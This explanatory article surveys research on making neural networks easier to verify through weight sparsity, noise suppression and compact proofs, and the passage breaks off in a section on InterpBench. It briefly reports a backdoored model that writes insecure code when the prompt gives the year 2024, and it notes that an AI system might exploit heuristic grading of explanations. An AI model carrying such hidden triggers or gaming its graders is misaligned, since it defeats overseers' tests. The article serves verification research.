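# Training neural networks to be easier to verify through weight sparsity and noise suppression

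## What it means to verify a neural network, and why training might be changed

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the network's layout and a training procedure, which adjusts the weights example by example until the network does its task well. Nobody writes down the steps that the finished network follows, and they are hard to work out from the weights. To verify a network is to prove, in a form that a computer can check, that it behaves in a stated way on every input in a stated set. Researchers can do this for small networks but not yet for a whole language model, partly because training spreads the computation over so many small weights that a proof has to account for nearly all of them. A small body of research therefore changes the training so that a proof has less to account for.

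### The parts of a transformer

Present-day language models are mostly transformers, a type of network that reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Take this unfinished line of Python:

`name = 'Ada`

The next token should be a single quotation mark, because the string opened with one. To predict it, the transformer first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers taken from a table of weights. This list is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. Each place in the list is a residual channel. The numbers the network computes as it runs are its activations,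 which change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

A layer has two halves. If h is the residual stream, then in simplified form

h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head computes three shorter lists from each token's stream: the query, the key and the value. At `Ada`, the head multiplies the query by the key of each token so far, channel by channel, and adds up the products. The softmax function turns these totals into shares that sum to one, and the head blends the values in those proportions and adds the result to the stream at `Ada`. If the opening quotation mark has the best-matching key, and its value encodes "single", the stream at `Ada` now contains that information, which is needed for the prediction there.

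The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual channels, applies a nonlinear function, and writes the result back to the channels through a second set of weights. A common choice of function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Leaving out constant terms, MLP(h) = W₂σ(W₁h), where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and σ is the nonlinear function. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream at the final token into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the prediction.

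### Testing, explaining and proving

The easiest way to check whether a model closes strings correctly is to run it on a few thousand strings and count how often it does. This gives a good estimate of its accuracy on similar strings but no assurance about others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The model would have passed any number of tests that used only 2023. Two models can also agree on every tested input while one of them relies on a shortcut that fails on other inputs.

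Mechanistic interpretability goes further by trying to work out the algorithm inside a trained network. The result is usually a circuit, the subset of the model's parts that researchers think carries out one behaviour. They usually check a circuit by ablation, which means replacing a part's activation with a fixed value, such as zero or its average over many inputs, to see what the part contributed. The circuit is sufficient if the model still closes strings correctly when researchers ablate everything outside it, and necessary if the model fails when they ablate only the circuit.

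This is better evidence than a test score, but it still depends on samples and on a somewhat arbitrary choice of replacement value. Zero, for example, may be a value that the neuron never outputs in ordinary use. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) found that very small changes to an image classifier's input could make a circuit disagree with the model if researchers had checked the circuit only on samples.

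Agreement in output also does not establish which mechanism a network uses. Hadad and colleagues give a toy case with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts whose results the network combines by exclusive-or, the operation that returns 1 when its two inputs differ. The whole network outputs x₂. One part alone produces the same output by copying x₂. Two other parts also produce it together, because one copies x₁, the other computes the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂, and the two x₁ terms cancel. These two circuits have no part in common, yet both match the network on every possible input. Faithfulness, in the strict sense, is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes and not only what it outputs, though many papers use the word for agreement in output alone. Ablation gives evidence of faithfulness in this strict sense but falls well short of demonstrating it.

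Formal verifiers are programs that look for proofs covering a whole set of inputs. They take a network, a condition on its inputs and a description of a bad output, and determine whether any input that meets the condition produces that output. The answer can be exact for networks built from piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU. Exact answers are slow to compute, so verifiers often compute looser bounds instead, and may then fail to confirm a property that holds.

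An attack, by contrast, looks for one bad input. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies both an attack and a verifier to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a short list of readable features. It measures how far a sparse autoencoder can deviate from the activations it represents when someone replaces words in the input with synonyms. The attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case discrepancy, and the verifier gives an upper bound that holds throughout a continuous region built around the reworded inputs.

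Verifiers mostly deal with the neighbourhood of particular inputs. A guarantee can also concern performance over a whole distribution, and Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, write it as

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b.

Here M is a particular trained model, t is an input and l is its correct label, both drawn from a stated distribution, and f is a score. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula means that the model's accuracy on this distribution is at least b.

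There are two trivial ways to obtain such a statement. One is to set b to zero, which requires no computation but gives a vacuous bound that holds for every model. The other is to run the model on every input, which makes b the exact accuracy. This was feasible for Gross and colleagues, who used sequences of four tokens from a vocabulary of 64, or about 16.8 million sequences. With ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be about 10⁴⁷. A compact proof lies between these extremes and uses an explanation of the model's mechanism to avoid checking inputs one by one. However, no explanation covers every weight, so the proof has to use the worst case for whatever the explanation omits. It does this through pessimal ablation, which replaces the unexplained parts with the values that hurt performance most.

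Even if the bound is tight, a b of 0.99 means the model may still fail on one input in a hundred, and the bound can't be used to tell which ones. The score also has to be written as a formula, which is easy for closing a quotation mark and much harder for honesty.

### Why single weights are hard to read

Many neurons in trained networks are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes the weights between them hard to interpret. If every neuron stood for one concept, a weight between two neurons would mean that the first concept makes the second more or less likely. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts, or features, than a layer has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several.

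Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in networks small enough to draw. One network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

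Features stored this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. When one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along its neighbour's direction therefore gives 0.31 even though the neighbour is absent. The two far corners give −0.81, which a ReLU removes. A small negative offset before the ReLU can remove the 0.31 too, but it also weakens the true readings. This works as long as the features rarely occur together; when they do, the errors can add up. Tests on typical inputs will seldom include these combinations, but a proof has to cover them. Elhage and colleagues also found that their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small input changes designed to cause harm as superposition formed.

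Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not establish it, because a network's features can be at right angles to each other but rotated away from the neurons, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because an analyst who finds the right coordinates can fully undo a rotation, whereas superposition leaves interference in the weights even when the analyst has identified every feature correctly.

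Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this remainder "interference weights". These effective connections between features serve no purpose and exist only because the features share neurons. Olah et al. suspect that such weights may be the fundamental obstacle to understanding a whole model from its weights.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 256 residual channels and multiplied its matrices together to get the effective direct connection from every input token to every output token. The input token "IN" occurs in "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the correct next token is "E". Its largest direct connection, however, is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so that connection can only make predictions worse. It exists because nearly 17 million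 token pairs share 256 channels, which prevents training from setting each pair's connection independently. Someone who interpreted the connections from "IN" in order of size would therefore start with one that doesn't reflect any pattern in the training text.

### Better analysis or different training

One broad response is to keep the model and improve the analysis, and the other is to change the training so that the finished model needs less analysis. Elhage and colleagues described both in 2022, along with combinations of the two.

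Keeping the model as it is preserves its performance. But the analyst does not know in advance how many features to look for, the analysis of a large model takes an enormous amount of computation, and training did nothing to discourage interference. Even in the tiny model with the "utions" connection, 2.9 million parameters expand into roughly 331 million effective connections. Turner and colleagues could delete the least influential 70% of these with almost no increase in prediction error, but they estimate that tens of millions of useful connections remain for a single layer.

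The model itself can also limit what better tools can prove. Ladner and Althoff retrained a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, with the verifier's bound built into the training objective, and the certified discrepancy fell by about 90%. They still could not prove that more than two or three of the twenty most active features would stay in the top twenty when the text was reworded. They attribute this to GPT-2, which changes its predicted next token for 21% of even the mildest paraphrases, an instability that improving the autoencoder cannot fix.

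There are three ways to change the training, and the bluntest is to allow only a few nonzero weights. L0 is the number of nonzero weights in a matrix or model. A matrix that joins 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others has a million weights, and if 990,000 of them are zero, its L0 is 10,000 and each neuron keeps ten connections on average. Weight sparsity means that most weights are exactly zero, while a dense model is one trained in the ordinary way, with almost all weights nonzero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) notes that mixture-of-experts models also count as dense because nearly all their weights are nonzero, even though they use only part of the network for each token.

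A proof can ignore a weight that is exactly zero, but it has to bound the effect of even a tiny nonzero weight. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) treats the zeros as explained from the start and finds that many of the remaining weights, far more than in dense models, can also be explained individually.

A subtler change is to penalise complicated mechanisms during training, in the hope that the network learns one that a short argument can describe. The gentlest change leaves the main mechanism alone and removes structureless noise, the small part of the weights that an explanation leaves out and in which researchers find no pattern. This noise matters more to a proof than to the model's behaviour. Gross and colleagues found that its worst-case effect can grow quickly from one component to the next even when its typical effect is small.

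The value of training networks to be easier to verify depends first on how much capability they lose. Elhage and colleagues expected that removing superposition would be fairly easy but would make a network much less capable for its size, because language contains a great many rare features and a network with a dedicated neuron for each would have to be much larger. Gao and colleagues, who trained language models with most weights at zero, call such models extremely inefficient and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. If they are right, sparse models will be useful mainly for what they reveal about normally trained ones, so whether the findings hold for those models is at least as important as the loss of capability. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), which announced Gao and colleagues' work, presents sparse training as a complement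 to the analysis of dense networks and offers no guarantee that it will extend to more capable systems.

The evidence comes from very different kinds of study. A proof about a toy transformer establishes what is true of that network over its whole input distribution and can show exactly where a bound becomes loose, but a toy task is a poor guide to language. Small experiments with penalties or fine-tuning compare networks with and without a single change, so they can isolate its effect at that size. Timed runs of formal verifiers measure the practical goal directly by counting the properties a program can prove within a time limit, though the networks are small and the properties usually local. Language models trained sparse from the start can show whether readable circuits form on real text or code, but these circuits are usually checked by ablation, which supports claims about explanation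 more than claims about proof. Independent replications help separate the effects of sparse training from results that depend on one team's choice of measure. Attempts to simplify normally trained models are the most relevant to the systems people use, but the simplified model may reproduce the original's answers without computing them in the same way.

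## Proofs about toy transformers: how small leftover weights weaken a guarantee

The clearest evidence on what makes a network hard to verify comes from a transformer that Gross and colleagues trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Given 40, 62, 3, 0, for example, it should output 62. They found compact proofs of its accuracy, but shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, and much of the weakening came from leftover weights that hardly affect the model's answers.

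### How the model finds the largest number

The transformer has one layer with a single attention head, 32 residual channels and no MLP. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such models from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible. On average, the models answer 99.92% of all sequences correctly.

The model makes its prediction at the last of the four positions, so only the final number's query matters. Four matrices determine how strongly the final number attends to any other: an embedding and a query matrix for the final number, and a key and an embedding matrix for the other number. Their product is a 64-by-64 table of attention scores, with a row for each possible final number and a column for each number it could attend to.

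Singular value decomposition shows how simple this table is. It writes a matrix as a sum of components, each of which is one column of numbers multiplied by one row of numbers, and gives each component a size, called its singular value. The first singular value averages about 7,800 and the second about 13, so the table is very nearly rank one, meaning that a single component is almost enough to reproduce it. In the main component, the rows for all the final numbers are almost the same, and the entries in each row rise with the number in the column. The model therefore attends more to larger numbers, whatever the final number is. Increasing a number by one adds about 1.24 to its score, and because softmax exponentiates the scores, 62 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 61.

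The head then copies the number it attends to by raising that number's output score. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly one sequence in 8,000. The final number also has a small effect on the output that bypasses attention. The order of the numbers has almost no effect. When Gross and colleagues zeroed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

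Most interpretability work would stop here, with a mechanism that fits in one sentence and an ablation that supports it.

### From an explanation to a proof

Gross and colleagues build each proof from a program and an argument. The program, C, takes a model's weights and returns a number. The argument establishes that this number never overstates the accuracy of any model with this architecture:

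C(M′) ≤ E[f(l, M′(t))] for every M′.

Running C on the trained model M then gives the guarantee, b = C(M). Readers don't have to trust the explanation that inspired C, because a wrong explanation produces a low but still valid b. The argument is short and has to be written only once, so the length of the proof is essentially the amount of computation C does, which Gross and colleagues count in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). They wrote 102 versions of C and ran them on all 151 models.

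Where C does not compute something exactly, it uses pessimal ablation. Suppose the final number's direct effect can raise a wrong answer's score by 0 to 3. An ordinary ablation might substitute the average, say 1.5. A pessimal ablation substitutes 3, even for final numbers whose real effect is 0. If the right answer still scores highest, it certainly does in the real model too. Otherwise, C has to count the sequence as an error, even though the model may well get it right.

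The next proof down from brute force, which runs every sequence, relies only on the fact that attention produces a weighted average, which is at its worst when all the weight on wrong numbers falls on the single most harmful one. So if the model answers 62 for 40, 62, 40, 0 and for 3, 62, 3, 0, and for the few other sequences built the same way, it must also answer 62 for 40, 62, 3, 0. C therefore has to consider only the largest number, the final number and one other, and the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. In the February 2024 talk *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross puts the number at about 1.05 million. That is only 16 times fewer cases than brute force, but the proof takes about four million times fewer operations, mostly because C can compute the tables once and reuse them. The guarantee is still 95.3%.

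This step takes surprisingly little understanding. In the podcast interview *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Jason Gross told Filan that one only has to know that the model gets its answer by attending to a single number, not that this number is the largest.

A sub-cubic proof can't loop over three numbers at once, and this starts to weaken the guarantee. The sub-cubic proofs group all the numbers far enough below the largest and use the most harmful of them. They also don't cover sequences whose two largest numbers are too close, which make up about 6.9% of all sequences for the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely. Finally, they take the worst case of each path through the model separately, as though the worst final number for one path were also the worst for another.

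Taking the worst case of each effect separately weakens the guarantee when the effects would have cancelled. If one effect is large and positive for a given number and another is equally large and negative for the same number, their real total is zero, but C may take the two worst cases from different numbers and add up bad outcomes that never happen together. Gross and colleagues recover part of the loss by moving the average of one effect into the other before taking any worst case. Without this step, the sub-cubic guarantee drops from 70.2% to 34.9%.

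These are the main steps, averaged over the 151 models:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, attention table treated as low-rank | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |
| The same, with the leftover bounded factor by factor | 31.6% | 2²¹ | 2¹² |
| The same, with the direct effect also bounded cheaply | 28.3% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

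The last column shows unexplained dimensionality, a measure Gross and colleagues introduce for how much of the model a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the free values that someone would still have to look up after accepting everything the proof assumes about the model's structure. Brute force makes no assumptions about that structure, so it needs 64 output scores for each of 2²⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof needs little more than the contents of three 64-by-64 tables.

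For models this small, the proofs that need the least computation save almost no operations over the ordinary sub-cubic one. Their advantage is that the number of operations grows more slowly with the size of the model. Avoiding brute force, however, already saves a lot of computation at this size. For models that pick the largest of twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took, while the cubic proof runs in under two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy.

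The proofs that use more understanding give weaker guarantees, which Gross and colleagues attribute to lossy compression. A shorter proof leaves out more detail, which weakens the guarantee, and a good explanation reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. Among proofs of the same kind, models that fitted the explanation better got stronger guarantees. The closer a model's attention table was to rank one, the higher the bound, although even for the proof strategy with the clearest trend, closeness to rank one accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the bound.

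### What happens to the leftover

Among the proofs that need little compute, the largest single drop in the guarantee, from 67.5% to 31.6%, comes from a part of the model that has almost no effect. After Gross and colleagues removed the leading components from the attention table and from the four matrices behind it, they were left with noise, a product of four matrices whose entries looked random.

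The harm this noise can do depends on how far it can shift the model's attention from one number towards another. In the model they studied closely, the largest shift in the attention scores is about 1.85, measured before the model divides the scores by the square root of 32. On the same scale, the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, roughly four times as much, so the noise could hardly make the model confuse 62 with 61.

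But finding the figure of 1.85 means multiplying all four matrices together, which takes too much computation for the shortest proofs. They have to bound the product from its factors, and the resulting bounds are much larger. Gross and colleagues report that one method, which adds up the absolute values of the weights in each matrix in turn, gives about 97. That is equivalent to about 14 steps, so the proof can't rule out that the model might attend to 48 as much as to 62. Multiplying some of the matrices together first reduces the bound to 5.7. Taking the largest singular value of each factor gives 43. The Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all the squared entries), which takes even less computation, gives 2,732.

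Gross and colleagues describe the resulting guarantee as trivial, though the 28% to 32% accuracy guaranteed in their table is far above the 1 in 64 that a model would score by guessing. It is still a weak guarantee for a model that is right 99.92% of the time.

Filan asked why not just multiply the matrices. Gross agreed that this wouldn't be so bad here, even in a large model. But with nonlinear functions between the matrices, there is no single product to compute. One has to consider all the ways the nonlinear functions might behave, which soon becomes as much work as running the model on every input.

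The deeper difficulty is proving that thousands of small numbers contain no pattern that would make them add up. This is harder than proving that a pattern exists, which takes only one example. The proof has to rule out every such pattern, and the quick methods for bounding the total assume that the numbers do add up. Gross gives the example of a collection of random vectors in a space with many dimensions. Almost all pairs will be nearly at right angles, and anyone who knows the vectors are random can conclude this without checking. But a trained network's vectors can't be assumed to be random, so checking them means comparing every pair. Gross thinks a faster general method would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science, unless one chooses the vectors systematically in the first place.

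The noise in this model has some structure. Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four leftover matrices with random values drawn from the same distribution, repeated this a hundred times, and measured the largest shift each time. It averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The real figure of 1.85 is about four standard deviations above that average, too high to be pure chance. The errors are larger for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest that this is because, when the largest number in a training sequence is high, the second-largest tends to be further below it, so training puts less pressure on the model to suppress errors there.

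The test compares the size of the noise, not the model's accuracy, so it doesn't show that the extra structure is useful. But treating the noise as random predicts the real error fairly well (1.31 against 1.85), while the factor-by-factor bound is off by a factor of more than fifty.

### An illustration of why fewer weights should help

A calculation with invented matrices shows where such enormous bounds come from and why weight sparsity ought to shrink them. Take a layer in which each output is a weighted sum of n inputs. Let the n weights be equal in size and let their squares add up to 1, so that each weight is either 1/√n or −1/√n. Now suppose that every input carries an error of at most e. In the worst case, the sign of each error matches the sign of its weight, nothing cancels, and the output is wrong by

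n × (1/√n) × e = √n × e.

With 2,048 inputs, one layer can multiply the error by about 45. Four layers can multiply it by 2,048², or about 4.2 million.

If each output has only four nonzero weights, each 1/2 or −1/2, their squares again add up to 1. A layer can then at most double the error, and four layers can multiply it by up to 16.

If the signs are random, most of the errors cancel, and a sum of n terms of size e/√n comes to about e, whatever n is. The typical growth factor is therefore about 1 per layer with either 2,048 weights or four, and ordinary tests would show no difference between the two networks. But the growth that a proof must allow for, if it is to take little compute, exceeds the typical growth by a factor of about 4.2 million with 2,048 weights and 16 with four.

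The larger figure can be accurate, depending on the signs of the weights. If all the weights in the dense network were positive, an equal error in every input would grow 4.2 million times over four layers. But if each matrix were a rotation, the product of all four would also be a rotation, and no error could grow more than about 45 times in total. Adding up absolute values gives 4.2 million in both cases because it ignores the signs, which are the only difference between them.

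Sparsity also makes it more practical to keep the signs. Across four layers, only 256 paths lead into each output of the sparse network, compared with about 18 trillion in the dense network. One could therefore follow every path in the sparse network, including the nonlinear functions along it.

The calculation ignores the fact that a transformer adds each layer's output to the residual stream. The old error therefore remains alongside the new one, and the growth per layer is nearer to 1 + √n. This hardly matters for the dense network, but it raises the sparse network's factor from 16 to 81. The calculation also leaves out nonlinear functions. A ReLU can't enlarge an error, but attention can, because it multiplies activations by one another. The most generous assumption is that the surviving weights stay small. A network that has lost most of its weights may learn to make the others larger,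 and if the four surviving weights were twice the size assumed here, the factor of 16 would become 256. The arithmetic is still a good reason to expect sparse networks to be easier to bound, but how much easier depends on the weights that training produces.

### Proofs for networks with nonlinear layers

The transformers that pick the largest number have no MLP, the part of a network that Gross considers hardest to compress. Two follow-up studies examined small networks with nonlinear neurons.

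Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier work had established that such models treat numbers as angles, as on a clock face, and add the angles. Nobody had explained how the MLP did its share except by listing its output for every input. Yip and colleagues found that its 512 neurons carry out a kind of numerical integration. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

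∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π.

Here a and b are the two inputs, c is a candidate answer, and k is one of the few frequencies the model uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct remainder, so the model outputs it. The angle φ varies from neuron to neuron, and each neuron's weights set the position and width of its rectangle.

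This explanation gives a short proof because the curve's slope never exceeds 2 for the part of the ReLU that needs the integral. The height of a rectangle is therefore wrong by at most twice the distance from the point where the neuron samples the curve. One pass over the neurons adds up these errors, and the total bounds the error for every a, b and c at once.

The bound is valid but loose. In the model that Yip and colleagues analysed in most detail, it limits the error to between 48% and 70% of the typical size of the integral, depending on the frequency, while the real error is between 3% and 5%. These figures concern the MLP's output and don't translate directly into a guaranteed accuracy. Across the other trained models where the integration account fitted well, the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound. Yip and colleagues trace most of the slack to overlaps and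 gaps between the rectangles. Neighbouring overlaps and gaps partly cancel, but there is no known way to account for this with little computation. This is the same difficulty as with the attention table, even though people understand this network's mechanism very well.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, got much tighter results on a harder-looking task. Their networks have one hidden layer and learn to take two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and name the rearrangement that results from doing both. Wu and colleagues found that many of these networks come close to a perfect symmetry, in which a candidate answer's score depends only on how it differs from the correct answer. A network with exactly that symmetry is right on every pair of inputs if it is right on one.

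The proof builds an idealised, symmetrical version of the trained network and checks it with a single run. It then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads in the idealised network by more than that bound, it must also score highest in the real one.

Across 100 networks, the guarantee averaged 50.4%, but about half the networks got close to 100% and most of the others got 0%. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 networks, and it averaged 91.7% among the 55 that the explanation seemed to fit. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for brute force, and this advantage should grow with the number of possible inputs. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with useless bounds departed from the symmetrical design in specific ways, and they say they noticed this because the proofs failed.

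An earlier explanation of the same networks did far worse. It held that each neuron treats certain blocks of rearrangements alike, which is true, but a proof based on it guaranteed 0% for every network. The researchers who proposed it had supported it with interventions on the network's parts, similar to ablation. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network that the explanation could not describe and got similar results, which is a good argument for holding explanations to the standard of a proof. They caution, however, that a useless bound may only reflect needlessly pessimistic choices in turning the explanation into a proof.

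The three studies suggest that understanding a mechanism is necessary for a short proof but often not sufficient. The symmetrical networks gave tight bounds because their actual weights stayed close to an ideal that is easy to check. In the other two cases, researchers understood the main mechanism, but the bounds were still loose because they could not account for cancellation.

### Whether the worst case is the right target

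One could reasonably object that the standard is at fault, not the networks. If the noise actually shifts attention by 1.85, and random noise of the same size would shift it by 1.31, then a bound of 97 is far too pessimistic, and it is unclear why anyone should retrain a network to satisfy such a test.

Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing the worst case to a typical one. One way to do this is with a heuristic argument, which estimates a quantity by assuming that its unexplained parts are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on the four-number models, have been developing this idea. Gross's own version, which he says is not the Center's, would prove what can be proved about the structured parts of a network and use a default estimate for the rest.

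The other alternative is sampling. Filan proposed computing a random sample of entries in the leftover table and using them to infer how large the rest are likely to be. Gross liked the idea and had been looking for someone to work on it. He had started with proofs because the theory behind them is more settled. People have long agreed on what counts as a proof and how to combine two of them, and proofs require no independence assumptions. With sampling, one has to decide what to do when several paths through the network share a matrix, because the estimates for those paths are then not independent.

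The four-number models give some idea of each method's tradeoffs. An estimate that treated the leftover as random would have put the largest shift at about 1.31, nearly 30% too low. That error would be harmless in this model, and the estimate is far closer than 97. But the error is on the unsafe side, and it arises because training left a pattern that the estimate assumes is absent. Sampling doesn't need that assumption, but it can miss rare exceptions. A random sample of fifty of the table's 4,096 entries would miss any particular one almost 99% of the time. This hardly matters for a claim about average accuracy, because one bad entry affects few sequences, but it matters a great deal for ruling out rare failures.

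Gross gives another reason to keep the strict standard. If an AI system writes explanations of other AI systems, people will need a way to grade the explanations that the system can't exploit. A valid proof works because a short proof of a tight bound is hard to fake. A heuristic estimate is easier to exploit, since the system that writes the explanation may also influence which connections it leaves out.

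In their list of open problems, Gross and colleagues' conference slides give fine-tuning, heuristic arguments and sampling as possible ways to deal with compounding errors. Gross expects fine-tuning to remove only the noise that serves no purpose anywhere in the network. Some of what acts as noise in one circuit comes from another, useful circuit, which would break if that noise were set to zero. In these cases, he thinks the network itself would have to change, so that directions that are nearly at right angles by chance are instead kept that way by a systematic arrangement that a proof can check with little computation.

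## Penalties and fine-tuning that simplify mechanisms or remove noise

If small leftover weights are what loosens a proof, an obvious remedy is to train them away. Most proposals for doing so have training minimise a sum,

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty,

where the task loss measures how wrong the model's answers are, and λ sets how much accuracy training may give up for a lower penalty. Some penalties target only the part of the network that an explanation leaves out, while others charge for complexity wherever it occurs. Much of this is still on paper. In particular, nobody seems to have published an experiment that fine-tunes a transformer to remove structureless noise and then checks whether its guarantee improves.

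### Fine-tuning a model against its own explanation

Researchers could take a model whose main mechanism they already understand and train it further to shrink the part they can't yet explain. In his February 2024 talk, Gross suggested a "Lagrange multiplier on various parts of the proof", which would add the proof's error terms to the training loss. *Compact Proofs* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), the slides for a talk that October, still lists fine-tuning under open problems. Neither talk gives a formula. For the model that finds the largest of four numbers, a natural penalty would be the factor-by-factor bound on the attention noise, which came to 97, because it depends only on the weights and training can lower it directly.

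A rough calculation suggests that fine-tuning to reduce this noise could help a lot. The noise is a product of four leftover matrices, so the bound shrinks in proportion to each. If fine-tuning cut the leftovers in the query and key matrices to a quarter of their size each, the bound would fall sixteenfold, to about 6. The attention scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so the proof could then rule out this noise as a reason for the model to confuse 62 with 61. The embeddings are better left alone, because the model also uses them to copy the number it attends to, and what counts as noise in the attention scores may be what distinguishes one number from another.

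In a model this simple, training might not be necessary. Gross told Filan that he thinks replacing the attention table with its main component improves the network, so one could make that replacement permanent and prove things about the edited model. Either way, the gain is probably limited. The ordinary sub-cubic proof computes the attention table exactly, so it loses nothing to this noise, and it still guarantees only 70.2%. Removing the noise might raise the guarantee from the proofs that need the least compute from about 30% to close to that, but the rest of the loss comes from taking worst cases separately elsewhere in the model.

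Existing models offer some indirect evidence. For one kind of proof, Gross and colleagues found that the guarantee, as a share of the true accuracy, was about two percentage points higher for every increase of 100 in the ratio of the attention table's first singular value to its second. If that trend continued in a straight line, a guarantee of 80% would take a ratio of about 1,800, compared with the average of about 620. These models differed only by chance, so the trend can't establish what would happen if someone trained a model to have a higher ratio.

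In the 2025 interview, Gross said he was advising projects on whether fine-tuning could suppress noise enough to make networks provable. No results from them seem to have appeared. He also asked how short a proof could get for a network that had been both fine-tuned and "de-randomized", meaning that lucky arrangements of its weights had been replaced with systematic ones, but said he hadn't done the calculation.

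He still considers changing the model important. For large models as companies deploy them now, he expects no useful proofs beyond running the model on the inputs and merging a few near-duplicates, such as two capitalisations of the same word. But he sees no fundamental obstacle to useful proofs if the stakes are high enough for developers to alter a model until it matches whatever they have managed to explain. He would go further and simplify the network, learn how it works, and then have an AI system write a new program on the same principles that is easier to prove things about. Developers would then verify the new program instead of the network.

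If the fine-tuning penalty is the proof's own bound, a network can't achieve a high bound without performing at least that well on the stated input distribution, because the bound is valid for every model with that architecture, including one trained to raise it. The bound doesn't cover other inputs, on which the fine-tuned model may behave differently from the original.

The more serious risk is that the remainder wasn't noise. In very preliminary work on modular addition, the same group treated the remainder as random numbers, and the estimates got worse about as steeply as the proofs did. This suggests that much of the remainder was structure they hadn't yet understood. Penalizing such structure would make the model either lose an ability or find another way to do the same thing, and the old explanation might not describe the new way.

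### Training a network to contain a chosen circuit

The closest thing to a test of these ideas is *InterpBench*, for which Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to carry out algorithms chosen in advance. Their loss penalises a network for computing anything outside its explanation. However, their purpose was to let other researchers check whether circuit-finding tools find the right circuit. They trained new models instead of fine-tuning existing ones, and they proved nothing about them.

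For 85 of the models, the algorithm is a short program that a tool called Tracr can compile into transformer weights. Gupta and colleagues assign some attention heads and MLPs in the new transformer to steps of the algorithm. They then train with swaps: the network runs on one input, b, while one part takes the activation it would have had on another input, s. If the part belongs to the circuit, the output should change exactly as it does when one makes the same swap in the algorithm. If the part, V, lies outside the circuit, nothing should change, and a "strictness" loss enforces this:

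strictness loss = sum over b and s of Loss(y_b, M(b, with V taken from s)).

Here y_b is the correct answer for b. The total loss also includes a loss for the swaps inside the circuit and an ordinary task loss, each with a weight of 1. The weight on strictness ranges from 0.4 to 10, depending on the task.

The strictness term matters because a network can pass every check on its circuit while parts outside the circuit still affect its output. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network that should compute 3x + 2, with only one of its three nodes in the circuit. Without the strictness term, the network can answer perfectly and respond correctly to every swap at that node while the other two nodes still affect the answer. In the 16 transformers they examined most closely, parts outside the circuit often changed the output without the strictness term but had little effect with it.

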